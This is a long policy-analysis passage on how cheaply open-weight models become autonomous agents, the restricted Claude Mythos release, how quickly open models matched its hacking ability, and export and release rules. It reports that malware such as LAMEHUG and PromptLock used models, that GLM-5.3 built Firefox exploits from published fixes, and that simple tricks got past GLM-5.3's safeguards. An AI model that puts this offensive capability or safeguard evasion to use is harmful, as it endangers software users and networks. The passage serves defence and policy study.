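A working agent needs little code. The agent in *mini-swe-agent*, a free program by the Princeton and Stanford team behind the SWE-bench tests, takes about 100 lines, plus a little more to connect it to a model and a computer. Its only tool is the command line, which is enough to read and edit files and run other programs. Gulati (2025) points out in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* that it doesn't use the special format in which many models request tools. It searches the model's reply for commands, so it works with any model that can write them. With Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

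The same team had built a more elaborate agent in 2024, with special tools for viewing and editing code. A year later, it found that better models no longer needed most of those tools. SWE-bench now runs different models in the small loop to compare the models themselves.

An outsider doesn't have to write even 100 lines, because OpenAI publishes the code of its command-line agent. A user can change where the agent sends the record, and any server that accepts the same format will work, including one that runs a downloaded model.

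The record also serves as the agent's memory, because the model retains nothing between calls. If each step adds *k* tokens and the software resends everything each time, *n* steps send a total of

*k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2 tokens.

After 100 steps of 500 tokens, the record is 50,000 tokens long, but the software has sent about 2.5 million because it resends the whole record at each step. Servers avoid most of the repeated computation by saving their work on the part of the record that hasn't changed. When the record gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that keeps the gist.

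Managing this memory well can improve results without any training. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on an earlier model in the GLM-5 series, describes a test in which the model searches the web for obscure facts. The model's accuracy rose from 55.3% to 62.0% when the software hid all but the five most recent tool results.

### Reliability over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *q*ⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but 37% of hundred-step ones.

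Real agents can recover from some mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs a share *c* of them, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

With *q* still at 99%, an agent that repairs four out of five mistakes finishes 82% of hundred-step tasks. The loop helps by showing the model the error message, but whether the model understands the error and tries something better depends mostly on its weights.

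Running a weak agent for longer does little good. According to Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its models before GLM-5.1 tended to make quick gains with familiar techniques and then stall, even when given more time. Z.ai says GLM-5.1 keeps improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls.

Developers teach this by having models practise on long tasks. For GLM-5, Z.ai collected real bug reports together with the repairs that programmers had made. It turned them into more than 10,000 practice environments in nine programming languages, each with tests that a correct repair must pass. The model attempts each task *K* times, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. The training software compares each reward with the average:

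Aᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_K) / *K*.

It then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an A of 0.75 and each failure has an A of −0.25. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Z.ai's system can run over 1,000 attempts at once on tasks that need different sets of tools. Few outsiders could build that, so how many of them can turn a downloaded model into an agent depends largely on whether there is a cheaper way.

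### What agent training costs outsiders

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, found a much cheaper way to train coding agents. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on records of a stronger model, GLM-4.6, at work. GLM-4.6's weights are also public, so no closed company could cut off the supply of these records.

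To produce the records, the researchers pointed the stronger model at a random function in a software project and told it vaguely that something was wrong there. The model made a change and then wrote a description of it, as a programmer would when proposing the change to colleagues. In a second attempt, it saw only the description and tried to reproduce the change. The researchers scored the match as

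r = (lines of the first change that reappear in the second) / (lines in the first change).

In training sets of up to 7,400 records, those with no match worked as well as those with a perfect match, although the researchers had expected to train only on good matches. They suggest that even a wrong repair shows the student model how to navigate a project and turn an intention into code. This removes the need for practice environments with working tests, which account for much of the expense of other methods.

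The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified with the record limited to about 32,000 tokens. The first four rows show the same Alibaba model with different training. Devstral-Small-2 is a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The projects did not all use the same agent software, so small differences in score mean little.

| Model | Agent training by outsiders | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | None | 24.4% |
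| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning | 42.2% |
| SERA-32B | Fine-tuning on GLM-4.6's records | 49.5% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | None | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | None | 60.8% |

SERA's training roughly doubled the original model's score. Beating the earlier fully open projects cost about $2,000, for the equivalent of 40 days of computing on one chip. Shen and colleagues put the cost of matching Devstral-Small-2 at $9,000. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* gives slightly different figures: about $400 to equal the previous best open project, and up to $12,000 to rival the best industry models of the same size. SERA reached SkyRL's level at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

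An agent for a single project costs even less to train. The researchers trained a model for $1,300 on 8,000 records that GLM-4.5-Air had supplied from Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The trained model solved 52.2% of the Django problems, compared with 51.2% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also did slightly better than GLM-4.5-Air on a second project but worse on a third. A group that cares about one kind of task may therefore get a useful agent for much less than the price of a good general one.

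These budgets leave out salaries, failed experiments and Alibaba's cost of training Qwen 3-32B. Even so, the team was small, with 32 chips and five researchers, according to a member quoted in GeekWire's *Ai2 cooks up open source coding agents*. In *Building open coding agent SERA*, Dettmers (2026) recalls an earlier, more modest stage, taking a model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench.

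GeekWire was also too generous in putting SERA on a par with top closed models. SERA's best score, with a longer record, was 54.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro had reached 74% in the 100-line loop. Copying a teacher can't close that gap, because the student rarely gets much beyond the teacher. Shen and colleagues thought that progress at the frontier might require reinforcement learning, and recent papers that use it for coding agents average 12 or more authors. Cheap training of this kind lets outsiders turn a modest model into a modest agent, but they need a much stronger model to build a strong agent.

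### Open-weight models that arrive trained as agents

The leading open laboratories have already done the expensive training needed to turn a model into an agent. After GLM-5's general training on 27 trillion tokens, Z.ai trained it on long records of agent work and then put it through three rounds of reinforcement learning. The second round focused on agent tasks, including programming, searching the web and making slides. In a test where the model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, GLM-5 finished with $4,432, close to Claude Opus 4.5's result.

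Z.ai describes GLM-5.2, from June 2026, as a model for long tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it scored 81.0, compared with 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it led all models, including closed ones, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running agent work. Z.ai did not disclose the model's training data or methods, but outsiders can use its agent skills without them because the skills are in the weights, and the licence allows commercial use. They can also train the model further with slime, the reinforcement-learning software that Z.ai uses and has published.

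Moonshot AI has similar aims for its Kimi models. It says Kimi K3 can sustain long engineering sessions "with minimal human oversight". In one test, K3 had up to 24 hours to work alone on an isolated computer, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and it did about as well as Claude Fable 5. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot team's own work on speeding up such code.

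These are the developers' own accounts, and government testers found that open-weight models still stall in long simulated break-ins. But the developers set out to make agents, so a person who downloads GLM-5.2 only has to add the loop, and would have to do extra work to confine the model to bounded tasks.

### Outsiders who already run such agents

Outsiders ran downloaded models as agents in the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and in the experiment where GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

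Attackers have used open-weight models too, though in the clearest early case the model had little freedom. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malicious software called LAMEHUG. It sent written instructions to an open-weight Qwen model, which returned commands that the software ran on the victim's computer to gather information and copy documents. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had written the instructions in advance, so the model chose only the commands to carry them out. LAMEHUG reached the model through a hosting service, which could have blocked its access.

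The next month, the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts as it ran. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody is known to have attacked a real victim with it. It shows that in 2025 a model small enough to run on a good home computer could write such scripts.

Many criminals do not need to download a model while companies sell capable AI. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. If the leading companies withdrew their agents, attackers like this one would have a stronger reason to download a model. There may therefore be more cases involving open-weight models in a services-only period than the small number documented so far suggests.

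### Whether published weights could stay bounded

A developer might try to publish weights that are useful for ordinary work but can't support a dangerous agent. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't achieve this, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Leaving out the agent training would slow outsiders down, but SERA shows that they can restore some of the missing ability cheaply, at least in a model of 32 billion parameters. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take far more chips to retrain.

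The more promising idea is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. When they were later trained on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, they also resisted learning the material far better than models that had learned it and then been trained to suppress it.

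Two things limit what this could do for a services-only window. First, the test stopped at 300 million tokens, and a determined group could use more. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples, is more than 30 times as large. Second, the filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. An agent with a search tool could therefore fetch into its prompt some of what the developer had kept out of the weights.

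Moonshot tried filtering on a model near the frontier. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model scored 81% on a hacking test and would otherwise have scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which cut its odds of success by a factor of about 2.2. But the filtered model's odds of success were still almost nine times those of its predecessor, so Moonshot's other improvements far outweighed the effect of the filter. If the previous model was safe to publish only because it was bad at hacking, this filter does not make the new one safe.

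The likely reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find out why a program crashes has much of the skill it needs to exploit the crash, and no developer would filter out debugging. Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts, which are easier to leave out. Filtering may therefore keep an open-weight model weak in some narrow subjects for a while. It is much less likely to produce a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking, or one that can do long tasks for its owner only when they are harmless.

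### Whether anyone needs agents

The ease of building agents would matter less if few people wanted them. Drexler argued that AGI agents "offer no compelling value" because people value AI for the jobs it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single job needs every ability. Developers can also test separate services one at a time. Drexler thought military and economic competition would create demand for AI that does particular jobs, while the desire for a single self-directed agent would come mainly from scientific curiosity and old ambitions.

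In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that AI that only gives advice will lose to AI that acts, partly because waiting for human approval limits speed. If approval takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can therefore at most double its speed. People also contribute less as the AI improves. In chess between human-computer teams, people at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 their mistakes were increasingly the cause of losses.

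Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a system that can't act. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when to hold back. His comparison also covers only performance and leaves out any harm the agent might do.

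Critics of the essay reply that most of a language model's intelligence comes from learning to predict existing text, which involves no action. GLM-5's training gives some support to both sides. Its general abilities came largely from 27 trillion tokens of existing text and code, but Z.ai still had to have it practise taking actions to make it good at long tasks.

Some readers of Drexler's report objected that he overlooked private motives. Services may give the productive economy everything it needs, but a person who wants more money would value an agent that could earn it with little supervision. Others pointed to war, where the side that waits for a person to coordinate its services might react too slowly. Drexler's report does mention agents built to maximise money, as a particularly difficult problem. He has since acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build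 than he had expected, and that a single model can combine abilities he had thought would need separate systems.

Gwern and Drexler disagree partly because Gwern used "agent" to mean any AI that acts, while Drexler meant only AGI agents. Customers have settled the question of whether AIs will become agents in Gwern's sense. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that laboratories make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That does not refute Drexler's narrower claim about AGI agents.

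Even if he is right, his argument supports expecting a services-only period only if agents are expensive to build. A company that has to spend a billion dollars will want a return, and may decide that services offer a better one. Someone who already has suitable weights needs only about 100 lines of free software and a computer to run them on, so they could build an agent just out of curiosity or malice. If 10,000 people could build such an agent and only one in a thousand wanted to, that would still be ten people.

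## The restricted release of Claude Mythos as a test

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before others had a similar model. Nobody has tried a services-only period, but this release provides dates that show how long one company could keep an ability scarce, and some evidence of what defenders did with the time.

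### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, calls Mythos Preview a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber ability to its strength in programming and reasoning. Within a few weeks, the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

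Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at the start, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. Everyone else lacked access, including Anthropic's ordinary customers and most of the world's security professionals.

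Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the release. It expected other developers, perhaps including some who would not be careful, to reach the same ability soon, and it wanted defenders to start first. It also lacked safeguards good enough to stop customers from misusing the model. It planned to develop those safeguards on a less capable model and eventually to sell models of this class widely.

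Anthropic's claim that its model is too dangerous to sell also advertises the model, so outside tests matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* largely supports the claim. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But it failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, but could not say how it would perform against good defences.

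### How soon others caught up

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, a competitor was selling a model of similar ability. On 25 April, 18 days after the announcement, raesene (2026) added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to *Pentest Tests*, a public log of AI models' attempts to break into vulnerable test systems. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed it in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Mythos Preview also remained clearly better at building attacks on browser flaws, so the two models were level only on some tests.

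On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic also began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners can use Mythos 5 without such safeguards in some fields. From then on, Anthropic mainly restricted certain uses of its best models.

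Open-weight models followed over the summer and autumn. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the weights would follow on 4 November.

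| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Mythos Preview | Days after Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 | – |
| By 25 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 18 at most | – |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 | 63 | 0 |
| 27 July | Planned deadline for Kimi K3's weights | 111 | 48 |
| About 28 August | GLM-5.3's weights | 143 | 80 |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro launched | 199 | 136 |
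| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 211 | 148 |
| 8 December | AISI compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 | 245 | 182 |

How long open-weight models took to catch up with Mythos Preview depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 doesn't qualify, because it completed The Last Ones only once in ten attempts and never gained full control through a browser flaw. GLM-5.3 is a better candidate. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote in late September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. By that standard, the interval was 143 days, or 4.7 months.

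However, GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview overall. Epoch AI placed its cyber capabilities level with those of the best closed models six or seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 fell short, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first convincing match, and the interval was 211 days, or 6.9 months.

The dates for Mythos 5 are clearer. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 136 days (about four and a half months) after Mythos 5, and anyone could download it after 148 days.

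All these intervals are at the short end of what Anthropic expected, or below it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, its researchers said the first such model had arrived. Attackers need only one, although the prediction was about many developers and may still turn out to be right.

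### The comparison of December 2026

AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on 8 December, 34 days after the weights were released. Until then, defenders had no official confirmation that a model this strong was free to download. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the designs and the counts.

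Doing Life is a small company network set up according to basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and has to complete a 23-step attack. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no login details and can reach only one website, which the builders deliberately made vulnerable. In Zero Energy, which is the hardest, the builders did not deliberately include an attack path, and a security review did not find one.

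| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Never finished; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Finished 0 of 12 attempts | Finished 0 of 12 attempts |

The table includes too few attempts to show which model is better, and AISI did not rule out modest differences. The failures on Zero Energy also don't prove that a model can't succeed on it, since a model with a 10% success rate would have a 28% chance of failing twelve times in a row (0.9¹² = 0.28).

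A successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in model usage fees. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per success on Doing Life, where three attempts in ten worked, and about $420 on the advanced version. Failed attempts may well cost more, because a model that gets stuck can keep generating text until it reaches its limit. Even so, these are small sums for access to a company's network.

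AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi K3.1 Pro just as Moonshot offers it, and Kimi refused nothing. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. It still matched the best closed models of June. Franzen describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with further training, so Moonshot reached that level in about three months without building a new model from scratch.

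Like The Last Ones, these networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made them easier to attack than many real networks. AISI did not test other cyber skills, such as building new attacks on browsers.

### What defenders did with the time

By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The June announcement doesn't give the number that had been fixed, but it says the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and fixing them. Many partners were using Mythos Preview to write fixes too, but maintainers still have to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else.

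Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a well-organised team could do with Claude Mythos. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after about 420 in the previous 14 months. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to the model and to the team's better methods for directing AI models and filtering out their false alarms. An organisation without such a team would probably have got less from the same model.

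Most organisations never got access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 100,000 need them, Glasswing had reached one in 500. This share understates Glasswing's effect, since repairing one widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. But repairs to Firefox don't fix a hospital's own old software.

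Anthropic widened access again on 6 October by letting security professionals apply to use its most capable models at three levels of access. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month.

### Attacks built from published repairs

A security fix can help attackers until users receive it. Firefox is open-source, so its developers publish code changes before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who understands a fix learns of a flaw in the version people are still running. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take rare expertise, so few attackers could do it.

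The Epoch AI study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build attacks on Firefox using only what was public on the day of each release. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting the attacker's web page would have been enough for files to be copied from a user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, and the fastest took 12 hours.

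A newcomer would have to spend more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test set-up and running preliminary trials. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without succeeding. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so later attempts should be harder.

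Closed models had this ability first. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It did the same with eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These rates are not comparable with Epoch AI's six out of six, because a Firefox release contains many fixes and an attacker needs to build working attacks from only one or two of them.

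Together, the Firefox studies suggest that Glasswing's success has a drawback, because a project that repairs flaws 14 times as fast also publishes 14 times as many clues for attackers. In April, hardly anyone outside the programme had a model that could use those clues, but by September anyone could download one. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, so even if every fix went into the next update, it would be public for three or four days on average before users received it. That is longer than GLM-5.3 needed to exploit a flaw from its fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

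A period of restricted access protects people only if defenders use it to deliver repairs as well as find flaws. A flaw that defenders have published but not yet repaired on users' machines may be more dangerous than one nobody knows about.

### Whether the restriction made a difference

Withholding Mythos Preview does not seem to have delayed open-weight models much. They took 4.7 to 6.9 months to match its ability. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for closed models on general sale, and in December it found that the lag had broadly held. If withholding a model deprived imitators of something they badly needed, the delay would probably have been longer.

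A single case can't settle the question, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump in ability and imitators could also learn from GPT-5.5, which went on sale almost immediately afterwards.

The restriction kept criminals from using Mythos Preview directly, apart from the risk of unauthorised access through contractors. After GPT-5.5 came out, though, most of the protection came from the safeguards on models that anyone could buy. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that four closed models on general sale had completed The Last Ones by late July. GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe, which could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, as sceptics concluded, or that the safeguards worked. Fasano and colleagues reported that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never got past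 Claude's. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Epoch AI's researchers also met no refusals when they had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox and described the work as a security exercise.

So Glasswing's partners had an advantage for several months even though similar models were on sale, because they could use an unrestricted model while attackers had only restricted ones or weaker open-weight models. Some partners had also started several weeks before the public announcement, so their head start was longer than the intervals in the timeline.

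### Why this was not a services-only period

Mythos Preview was an agent from the start. Without human steering, it found nearly all the flaws that Anthropic described in April and built many of the attacks on them. Anthropic controlled who could use it but did not try to confine it to bounded tasks. There was therefore no services-only period for this level of hacking ability.

Glasswing's partners had something closer to a service lead, in which agents exist but defenders have something better. Later tests suggest that closed models have kept a lead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both closed models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed there twelve times. By the time open-weight models reached the level of June, closed models had moved well beyond it. This helps hospitals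 only if they can use the better models for defence, and AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

The case also provides little evidence of what an agreement among all the leading companies could achieve, because there was none. OpenAI was free to sell GPT-5.5 and did so. If every leading developer had held back, attackers would have had no comparable model to buy, and an open-weight one might have taken longer to appear.

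Hacking may spread faster than other dangerous abilities. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack has worked, so a developer can have a model practise thousands of times a day, and the skill overlaps with ordinary programming. An ability such as designing a new pathogen is harder to practise, because testing a design takes a laboratory and weeks of experiments. Open-weight developers might need longer to match a closed model at such abilities than the seven months or less they needed to match Mythos Preview.

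## Rules that could slow the spread

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as a turning point in American policy. *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the controls because Anthropic had added safeguards. A closed model runs on computers its developer controls, so customers can lose access overnight and get it back a few weeks later.

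### Why timing matters so much

No government could have done this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, a month after Moonshot published the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that a closed laboratory can patch a model after someone finds a way round its safeguards, but nobody can recall published weights. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the Commission used this power on an open-weight model, the developer could delete its download page, but everyone who already had the file would keep it.

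A rule can therefore protect only abilities that no open-weight model has yet reached, and open-weight models keep improving while legislators debate. Suppose a rule takes *m* months to come into force and open-weight models trail closed ones by *L* months. When the rule starts, the public can already download everything that closed models could do *L* months earlier. So the rule protects only abilities that closed models first reach at least

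*m* − *L* months from now.

If open-weight models lag closed models by six months, a law that takes two years to pass and enforce will be too late to keep open-weight models from gaining any capability that closed models reach in the next 18 months. Even two years would be quick, since the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began more than five years later, in August 2026.

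Each of the measures under discussion slows some routes of spread and leaves others open.

| Measure | What it slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on publishing weights | Downloads of new models | Older downloads, theft, training from scratch |
| Rules against distillation | Copying a closed model's answers | Copying open-weight models, independent research |
| Chip export controls | Training new models, running many agents | Downloads, smuggled chips |
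| Security duties | Theft and leaks | Downloads, distillation, training from scratch |
| Caps on training compute | Training more capable models | Better methods under the cap, older downloads |
| International agreement | Any of these, in the countries that join | Countries that stay out, secret projects, older downloads |

### Limits on publishing weights

No major government forbids publishing the weights of a capable model. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. Giving this access is voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order cannot be used to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing models. The government can examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted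 partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

On 4 August the White House showed companies the details of its framework for testing AI models, but it had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework leaves out open models. Xinhua, citing American press reports, wrote in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, though the government might add open-weight models later if they make a leap in ability.

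This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. If a review misses a danger in a closed model, the developer can still withdraw the model or add safeguards. With an open-weight model, the review before release is the only chance to catch the problem. The exemption does less harm while American open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, because tests of the closed models give some warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not cover them even without the exemption.

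The EU's rules do apply to open-weight models. The AI Act spares most free and open-source models some paperwork, but not those it classes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the training of a language model is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on 27 trillion tokens, the amount Z.ai used for GLM-5's general training, the training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, over the EU AI Act's threshold. The developer of a model over the threshold has to test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. The Act does not ban publishing the weights, but it could make publication unlawful in practice if the developer has no other way to reduce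 a serious risk. The Commission would have to establish that before the weights were published.

China regulates services more than weights. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to those who offer a service to the public in mainland China and exclude developers who do not. According to The Next Web, Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford observes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. China could end most of the current spread by telling a handful of companies to stop publishing weights, but nothing in these rules suggests that it will.

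### The debate after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and said it would publish the weights within about ten days, which left a short time to debate the release before it happened. Within days, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration wanted to ban advanced Chinese models (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft".

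Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes two camps in Washington. One wants to keep Chinese models out of American infrastructure, citing security risks and stolen intellectual property. The other, which includes many software engineers who rely on these models, worries about the cost of losing them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so he had a commercial reason to say so.

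Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took the opposite side. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Ball warned a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". He was concerned that free models would discourage investment in frontier models. Сизов (2026) adds in *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* that Ball soon retracted his claim that open-weight models necessarily slow development and his view that regulatory pressure was the White House's best strategy. Slower development might not be bad for a services-only period, since others would have fewer new abilities to copy.

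Opponents of a ban argued that it would not achieve its purpose. According to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, American researchers would fall behind them, and the models would be just as dangerous because everyone outside the United States could still get them. The argument is right about criminals, who would ignore a ban or work from another country. But a ban could still reduce ordinary companies' exposure to hidden flaws in the models. Chinese developers would also lose American customers, which might leave them less money for the next model.

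The administration eventually chose a much narrower measure, ordering federal civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI products and services. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that the order "severely harms" Chinese companies. The order affects what American civil servants use but does not change the supply of weights.

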